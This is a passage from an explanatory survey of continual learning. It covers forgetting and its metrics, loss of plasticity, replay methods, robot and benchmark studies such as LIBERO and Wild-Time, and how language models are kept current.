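Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis. Suppose the basis for the button problem also contains every fixed rule that uses the last twenty actions and observations. The agent that waits ten steps after a loss is now in the basis, so it has reached the basis from the start. The agent and the button are unchanged, but the agent is no longer a continual learner and the problem is no longer continual. Abel and colleagues proved that, apart from a special case, every continual problem becomes non-continual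 under some other basis.

They give two replies to the objection that this makes the definition empty. They suspect that any definition involving learning and convergence needs an arbitrary reference point of this kind. They also point out that the basis is not arbitrary in practice, because designers choose a network that fits their resources and a rule for updating it. The second reply is more convincing. For a language model, the natural basis is the set of all parameter settings, so a model with frozen parameters is one fixed member, however well it adapts to the conversation in its prompt. Someone who wants to count that adaptation as learning has to choose a different basis, which at least makes the disagreement explicit.

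In a continual problem, no policy in the basis, the set available to the agent at any one moment, can be optimal. The available policies must therefore be limited in some way, which is the usual situation under the big world hypothesis.

The definition does not mention forgetting. Behdin and colleagues distinguish continual problems, where a learner benefits from continuing to adapt, from continual solutions, the algorithms people use for those problems. Forgetting is a difficulty with the networks in those solutions, and most continual-learning research has focused on reducing it.

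### Forgetting

A neural network stores what it has learned across its parameters. Training on new data changes those parameters, which can damage the network's performance on earlier tasks (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*).

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) describes this forgetting in a real robot that learned to make one kind of sandwich after another. Right after learning the steak sandwich, it completed all four steps. After it learned one more task, it skipped the steak and handled only the bread. Three tasks later it dropped the bread beside the plate, and four tasks later it completed no step at all.

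The most common remedy is replay, which mixes examples from old tasks into the training data for new ones. With replay, the same robot could still make its first sandwich four tasks later, although it sometimes dropped the filling. Replay preserves an old skill only while the training data still includes enough examples of it. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars learned four parking tasks in sequence. Two algorithms got much worse at perpendicular parking after training moved on to diagonal parking. A third, which trained on stored experience, kept its performance as long as enough samples of the old tasks remained in storage.

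Researchers measure forgetting by testing the learner on every task so far after each stage of training. Suppose the wildlife robot learns to spot three animals one after another, with these accuracies:

| Training so far | Deer | Foxes | Badgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 90% | | |
| Deer, then foxes | 70% | 88% | |
| Deer, foxes, then badgers | 60% | 80% | 86% |

Write $a_{k,i}$ for the accuracy on task *i* after training on task *k*, and *T* for the number of tasks. Two standard scores are average accuracy and backward transfer:

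$$\text{ACC}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{T,i},\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,i}-a_{i,i}\big)$$

Here the average accuracy is 75.3%. Backward transfer is the average of −30 and −8, or −19 percentage points, and a negative value means forgetting. A third score, negative backward transfer, also counts the losses along the way:

$$\text{NBT}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{k=i+1}^{T}\big(a_{i,i}-a_{k,i}\big)$$

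For deer, the average loss over the two later stages is 25 points, and for foxes it is 8. Badgers count as zero because no training followed them, so the score is 33/3 = 11 points, or 0.11. A positive score means forgetting.

A learner that does not change gets a perfect score for forgetting, so a system that looks stable may have stopped adapting. Fast progress on new tasks can also hide a loss of performance on old ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting performance on old tasks separately from learning of new ones.

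Forgetting can also be the right response. When the clinic in the earlier example began checking flu diagnoses in a laboratory, some of the old labels became wrong. A model that kept reproducing them would score higher on backward transfer but make worse predictions.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a long series of easy tasks, each of which was to tell two classes of ImageNet picture apart, such as cats and houses. A thousand classes give half a million pairs, so the tasks could continue almost indefinitely without getting harder on average. The networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse.

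Forgetting cannot explain this decline, because each network was tested on the task it had just learned. In a second experiment, the researchers ruled out forgetting by continuing to train the network on all the old classes as they added new ones, five at a time, from another image dataset, CIFAR-100. Up to about 40 classes, the network trained this way did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

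A network can lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning, even when its environment stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. The data it learned from had changed as it improved, and most units in its network had stopped responding.

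Two kinds of remedy worked against the loss of plasticity. One was a penalty that keeps the parameters small, though on the walking task it made them too small for the robot to settle into good behaviour. The other was continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step and prevented the loss entirely on CIFAR-100. Several popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

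There is also a formal measure of plasticity, which David Abel and colleagues proposed in 2025. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, describe it as the most that an agent's observations can influence its actions over a set of environments:

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ I(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d})$$

Here *I* is the information that flows from the observations *O* in one period to the actions *A* in another. An agent could have a high *I* without learning anything, simply by copying each observation into its next action.

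### Two tests for one learner

| | OOD generalisation | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the learner update on the new data? | No, in a zero-shot test | Yes, again and again |
| Which data count towards the score? | Data from a distribution it has not trained on | Usually the tasks it has already trained on, including the latest |
| What does failure look like? | Errors on first contact with new data | Forgetting old tasks or failing to learn new ones |

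The two tests overlap in forward transfer, which measures how earlier training affects a task the learner has not yet trained on, and so is a kind of zero-shot score. In the parking experiment, learning perpendicular parking slightly improved performance on diagonal parking before the cars had practised it. The usual forgetting scores do not measure performance on untrained tasks, so a learner can do very well on them without generalising.

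### A robot that remembered only the original scenes

In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in one model. For each of four task suites, they trained the robot-arm model π0 on ten simulated tasks in sequence. Half of every training batch came from the current task and half from a store of 1,000 frames per earlier task. After each stage, they tested the model on all the tasks it had trained on so far, in both the original scenes and the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. The forgetting score in the table is negative backward transfer.

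| Suite | Success just after learning: original scenes | Success just after learning: altered scenes | Forgetting: original scenes | Forgetting: altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79% | 52% | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | 91% | 64% | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 72% | 47% | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 56% | 18% | −0.036 | 0.16 |

In the original scenes, the model forgot almost nothing and improved slightly in three suites, but in the altered scenes its success on a task often fell to about zero after one or two further tasks.

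The forgetting score for LIBERO-10 is only 0.16 because the model's success rate there was low just after learning. A success rate cannot fall below zero, so the forgetting score cannot exceed that initial rate. Dividing the forgetting score by the initial success rate shows that the model lost about three quarters of its initial success in Spatial and Object, and nearly nine tenths in Goal and LIBERO-10.

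The replay store is a plausible cause, because it held only original scenes, so training did not correct the model when it got worse at altered ones. Part of the loss may have come from prolonged training on the original scenes rather than from learning the tasks one at a time. In Fei and colleagues' tests, π0 also did badly with a changed camera, although it had not learned the tasks one at a time. Training a model for equally long on all ten tasks at once would help separate these explanations.

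In Spatial and Object, the few remaining successes occurred at the same tasks and stages whether the camera, the lighting or something else had changed. Ruiz and colleagues take this as a sign of a common cause. They looked for it inside the model and found that the part that processes images stayed fairly stable, while the parts that combine images with language and choose movements drifted more.

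They also used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict the positions of the gripper and the object it had to move. Probes fitted and tested on original scenes worked best. On altered scenes, the same probes' predictions were usually worse than guessing the average position. New probes fitted on altered scenes recovered much of the lost accuracy.

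The model therefore still represented where things were, but in a different form from the one it used in the original scenes. If the part that chooses movements had learned to use only the original form, the robot would fail even though the information was there. The researchers found only an association between the change in form and the failures, because they did not alter the representation to see whether the robot improved. The old probes also transferred badly at nearly every stage of training, so the change in form alone does not explain why performance got worse over time. The study used one model, one replay method and one random seed.

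### The same rules in a different room

A model can also fail to reuse knowledge it has not forgotten. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) distinguishes the rules of an environment, such as what the action "forward" does, from its physical details, such as where the walls are. If only the physical details change, a continual agent should be able to reuse what it knows. If some of the rules change, it should adapt, and if the rules are new, it has to learn them.

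They tested the first and easiest case with an agent that turns and moves on a grid of four rooms. Two learning methods, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, each learned a world model that predicts the result of the agent's next action. The models trained in one room for 100,000 steps, and the researchers then tested them in the others without further learning. The score compares the error *E* in the new room with the average error in the training room:

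$$G=\log_{10}\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{\bar E_{\text{train}}}$$

A score of 1 means the error is ten times as large. When the model received the agent's coordinates and direction, its errors increased in the new rooms, especially when both coordinates were outside the training range. When it received the direction and the distances to the nearest obstacles, its errors stayed much more stable. When it received all of this information, its results were in between.

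The new rooms also had different layouts, so Mesbah and Wu tested the effect of position alone by moving the training room 26 or 39 cells to one side and changing nothing else. The coordinate models still got worse. If the room's horizontal coordinates ran from 0 to 12, a move of 26 cells makes them run from 26 to 38, entirely outside the training support. "Forward" still moves the agent one cell, but a network trained on the old range may not extend that rule to the new one. In the distance encoding, standing three cells from a wall produces the same numbers in both places, so that model's inputs have not shifted.

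Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that the distance encoding suits this test unusually well because it ignores the room's location by design. They measured the error of one-step predictions, not how much reward an agent would lose. Each model was also trained in only one room, and training in several might have taught it that location is irrelevant. The experiment still shows a problem for continual learners. An agent that retrains whenever its errors are large may spend its time relearning some rules and risk forgetting others.

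### Data ordered by time

The *Wild-Time* benchmark (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compares methods from both fields on data that changed naturally over the years. Models were trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. The continual-learning methods trained on the years in order. The invariance methods, including versions of IRM and GroupDRO, mostly treated overlapping periods as separate domains. The table shows accuracy, except in the row for deaths, which shows AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk.

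| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | Best continual method, later years | Best invariance method, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 44.3% | 53.7% |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 63.4% | 78.0% |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
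| Subject of a research paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 50.4% | 47.8% |

Neither family consistently beat ERM, even with the advantage of picking its best method for each task with hindsight. On every task, every method was less accurate than ERM had been in the training years. Continual methods helped with readmissions and research papers, perhaps because training on the years in order fits a model most closely to the latest ones, which resemble the near future when change is gradual. They did about ten points worse than ERM on satellite images and deaths in hospital. Results also varied a lot between random seeds on some tasks.

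These models stopped learning before the test, so the table measures OOD generalisation even for the continual methods. Yao and colleagues also ran a version in which they kept updating the models and tested them each time on the next few periods. Most of the conclusions were the same. Invariance methods did better than continual ones on the yearbook photos and the two hospital tasks, though the invariance methods had the advantage of unlimited storage for old data.

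Updating can bring large gains when a model is badly out of date. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) trained a model to predict how long vehicle repairs would take, using data from 2013 to 2020. Further training on four months of data from 2021 raised the model's accuracy on the following four months of data from 19.55% to 34.08%.

A model with broad prior training can do better than local models that keep updating. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) studied heat demand in district heating networks. Retraining local models in response to detected drift reduced their average error by 4.4% in 2021 and by 18.4% in 2024, as their original data from 2020 grew older. But two general forecasting models that had never trained on the heating data remained the most accurate throughout.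 These models use recent measurements as input for each forecast, so they adapt to change without updating their parameters.

### Learning at Bosch without the old data

Retraining on everything is often the simplest way to avoid forgetting, but a company may be unable to keep all its old data. The method of Janetzky and colleagues, called ReCL, recovers approximate examples from the network itself. It relies on a theoretical result about a broad class of networks, that training tends to leave the parameters θ close to a weighted sum of the network's gradients on its training examples. ReCL starts with random inputs $x_i$ and adjusts them and their weights $\lambda_i$ to make this difference small:

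$$\Big\lVert\,\theta-\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)\Big\rVert^2$$

Here Φ is the network's output. The adjusted inputs come to resemble the old training data, and ReCL mixes them with the new data for the next round of training. Unlike ordinary replay, ReCL needs no stored examples or separate generator.

In a later version of the paper, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) applied ReCL at the engineering company Bosch. One test was to predict when equipment in a high-volume precision-machining process would need maintenance. Another used streaming data from machines. They report large performance gains in all their experiments.

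This setting suits continual learning because data keep arriving and storing the full history is often impractical. One obstacle, however, is data governance. If a company has to delete records for legal reasons, reconstructing them from the network's parameters might break the same rules. ReCL protects performance on kinds of data the model has already learned from, but this does not prepare the model for a kind of wear that no machine has yet shown.

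### How developers keep language models current

Most providers of large language models train on fixed datasets and release new models every few months, according to Behdin and colleagues. Between releases, a model's parameters usually stay the same. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes retraining, which replaces a model's parameters, from continual learning, which is designed to accumulate knowledge. Full retraining can change behaviour on any task, so developers have to retest the whole system before release.

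Companies that adapt models for a particular industry often maintain several at once. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes families of versions, in which a general model is adapted into an industry model and then into models for single applications. A common way to improve a deployed model is to find questions it reliably gets wrong, identify the concepts behind them and generate training examples about those concepts (*LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, 2026).

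Replay also helps language models. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its replay method consistently reduced forgetting in models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. It also reports that forgetting is fastest at the start of a new task. In a small model, the loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step in the first 60 steps and by 0.0010 per step between steps 120 and 180. This supports replaying old examples more often early in a new task.

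A small amount of replay may be enough to protect a fragile skill. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a model whose reasoning skill was fragile because it had learned by training repeatedly on the same solutions. In one later stage of training, the model lost an extra 13.1 points because of this fragility. When one sixteenth of each batch came from the model's earlier training texts, the extra loss was only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not try replay in their harsher tests.

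*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) measures how long models remember the answers to questions. It defines memory half-life as the number of later tasks after which accuracy on a task falls below half its original value.

| Question set | Plain fine-tuning | Best single method | Best combination of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-QA | 1 task | 4 tasks | 19 tasks |
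| LLM-QA | 1 task | 6 tasks | 32 tasks |
| Real-QA | 2 tasks | 11 tasks | 44 tasks |

These are large improvements, but accuracy kept declining under every method. The scores also measure only how well the model remembered what it was taught, so they do not show whether it could apply an old fact to an unfamiliar problem.

Some systems store lessons as text instead of changing the model's parameters. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), a model reviews each completed task and writes up to three short notes. It is instructed to leave out names and other task-specific details so that the notes will apply to similar tasks later. This method cannot overwrite the model's parameters, but the notes can still interfere with each other in the prompt. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that learning several tasks within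 one prompt also causes forgetting, because examples from one task reduce the influence of examples from another. A longer prompt reduces this forgetting but does not eliminate it.

### How each ability affects the other

Good generalisation makes continual learning easier because the learner has less to change. In the grid of four rooms, an agent using the distance encoding would have avoided most of its relearning. Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection*, found a similar benefit in factories that refurbish used products. Combining features from several levels of a pretrained network reduced forgetting and improved generalisation to new products.

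Continual learning can help out-of-distribution generalisation by exposing a learner to more domains. A classifier trained in ten reserves, one after another, can learn which features are stable across all ten, but only if it still has data from the earlier reserves or has kept enough of what it learned from them. Otherwise, it is learning from a single domain, the latest reserve.

Out-of-distribution generalisation and continual learning can also conflict. The robot model in Ruiz and colleagues' experiment lost its ability to handle altered scenes while it learned new tasks, and the forgetting score on the original scenes did not reflect this loss. Adding altered scenes to the replay store might protect that ability, but only for the kinds of change those scenes include. Methods that protect old knowledge by limiting changes to the parameters typically slow down new learning.

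A learner designed only to generalise can adapt less well. A cow-and-camel classifier that has learned to discard the background cannot use it, even during a long stay in one place. A learner could avoid this by keeping both cues, relying on shape in a new place and switching to the background once enough labelled photos show that it is reliable there.
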